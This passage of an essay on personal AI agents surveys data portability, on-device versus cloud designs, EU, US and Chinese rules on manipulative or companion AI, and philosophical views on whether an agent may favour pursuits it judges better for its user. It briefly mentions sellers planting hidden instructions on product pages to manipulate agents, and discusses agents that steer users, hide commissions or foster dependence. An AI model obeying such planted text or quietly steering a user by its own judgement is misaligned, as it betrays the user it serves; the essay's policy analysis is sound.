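Portable records would make it easier for Mara to leave an agent that served her badly. Alex Komoroske, a former Google manager who is building a product of this kind, wants people to keep their own private context and take it wherever they go. In Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, he compares this to desktop software, where several programs can open the same file. He also argues that a system probably isn't serving your interests if you aren't paying for the computing it uses.

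European law already gives people part of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them obtain personal data they have provided, in a format that another service can read. Regulators interpret this to include records of what people did, but not what a company inferred or generated from those records. Mara could therefore take her messages and viewing history, but she might have no right to move the agent's past suggestions or what may be one of the most useful things in the file, its note that she gives up on anything scheduled before nine.

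An agent that ran on her own computer would solve some of this, because the notes would already be hers. Ding and colleagues describe a compromise in which the main copy of the record stays on her device and the agent asks larger models in the cloud for help when needed. It might ask for beginners' string classes on weekday mornings without sending her name or her history. She could inspect, correct, export or reset the record.

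Running everything at home is harder. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would remain infeasible for some time, and Komoroske calls local models inconvenient. He prefers "confidential computing", in which a data centre processes encrypted records that the centre's owner can't read. Neither arrangement guarantees good advice. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent learning locally can still mistake a passing mood for a lasting preference. Losing a laptop could also mean losing three years of notes.

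### What the law covered in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies to any type of product, including a general personal agent, but only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that ruined Mara with a fraudulent investment might meet that test, but one that steered her towards three years of serials probably wouldn't.

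On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which deals with agents more directly. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would cover both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many sellers. When Mara first used an agent, she would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider received payment for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to tell her and get her confirmation, whatever setting she had chosen.

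The rule would make the 5% commission on the online course visible. But it applies when an agent proposes a contract, and Mara would usually be harmed because the agent never mentions hospital radio. The Act's general rules would also forbid traders to leave out important information or hide their commercial intent when this affects a consumer's decision, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A court might apply these rules to a biased list of suggestions, but it is less clear that they would cover a free activity, since they concern consumers' decisions about products.

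The proposal would also let adults switch off features that encourage excessive use, including unprompted notifications, streaks and simulated relationships, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). William Fry notes that this applies to products designed or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use. If a regulator put Mara's agent in that group, she could presumably keep using it for errands and turn off its unprompted suggestions about her evenings.

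The European Commission would gain powers to inspect companies, demand explanations of their algorithms, and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*. Inspections and explanations could reveal practices that users can't see. The powers would cover large companies whose breaches affect consumers in at least two-thirds of member states.

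William Fry points out that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't mention sellers who manipulate the agent itself, for example with hidden instructions on a product page. The proposal also wouldn't force sellers to admit agents. In the United States, an appeals court recently lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court treated the user who directs the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of a federal computer-crime law. The ruling helps independent agents but doesn't give them a general right of access.

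None of the new European rules is in force. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure in early December, and the rules would apply only a year after a final version took effect.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship. An agent that only handles errands would probably fall outside both laws, but one that remembers private jokes and asks how its user is feeling might be covered. The laws mainly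 require operators to make clear that the user is talking to software and to respond properly if the user mentions suicide. California adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break. Neither law regulates which activities an agent suggests.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. An agent that acted as Mara's friend would fit that description much better than one that booked her lessons. The draft told providers not to design these services to replace social contact or create dependence, and to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The ban on designing for dependence addresses the long-term worry about personal agents more directly than anything in the two American laws. But the two-hour reminder would miss a person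 who depends on an agent for every decision and uses it for only five minutes a day.

### May an agent favour projects it judges better?

Even a loyal agent that isn't paid to advertise has to decide what to suggest first. It may suggest the cello because it thinks playing would suit what Mara wants, which is ordinary advice. It may also judge that learning an instrument is a better way to live than watching serials, whatever she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on that second kind of judgement on behalf of another adult.

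Liberals generally say no. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force her to do anything, though it is a good reason to argue with her. Many later liberals want governments to stay neutral about what makes a life good. That concern applies to agents too, since one company's agent might advise most of a town. On this view, Mara's agent should describe the serials and the class fairly and rank them by her own aims. But her aims are unsettled, and no order is neutral. If the agent follows her record, serials come first. A liberal agent would do better to ask her or show her a varied list.

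Perfectionists think some pursuits really are better than others and that institutions may support the better ones. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people need a range of worthwhile options to live autonomously, and that governments may help provide them. A perfectionist agent could rank the string class above the next serial because playing would develop Mara's abilities. Raz also thought there are many good but incompatible ways to live, so his view gives the agent no reason to prefer the cello to the choir.

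Somebody would have to decide what counts as worthwhile, and the tastes of one company's staff could then affect millions of people. The staff might also be wrong about serials, which Mara may watch attentively and discuss with her sister for hours. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objects that even gentle support for better pursuits treats adults as unable to choose well for themselves. A perfectionist can reply that listing a class first takes nothing away from Mara, but this is true only while the serials stay on the list.

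Under a consent-based rule, an agent may favour some projects if its user has asked it to. Mara could tell her agent that, for three months, it should suggest things that need practice before it suggests serials, and argue with her if she wants to skip a lesson. The preference for demanding pursuits would then be her own. But many people will never give such an instruction, including some who have felt lost since their jobs ended, and each of their agents will follow its default settings.

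It seems best for the agent to follow what Mara has consented to, and otherwise to offer a varied and fairly described list. Perfectionists are right that this list should include some demanding pursuits even if nothing in her record points to them, because people seldom ask for what they have never encountered. The agent can also give its opinion openly. It might tell Mara that she would get more from the class than from another serial, since she has said that she misses the quiz team. She can then disagree, which she couldn't do if the agent quietly stopped mentioning serials. On riskier choices, Erickson similarly thinks an agent could tell an adult about vaping and warn her of the risks, as an adviser and not a moral authority.

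If Mara listened to all this and still chose the serials, an agent on the liberal or consent-based view would drop the subject until she raised it. A perfectionist agent might mention the cello again next spring, as some good friends would.
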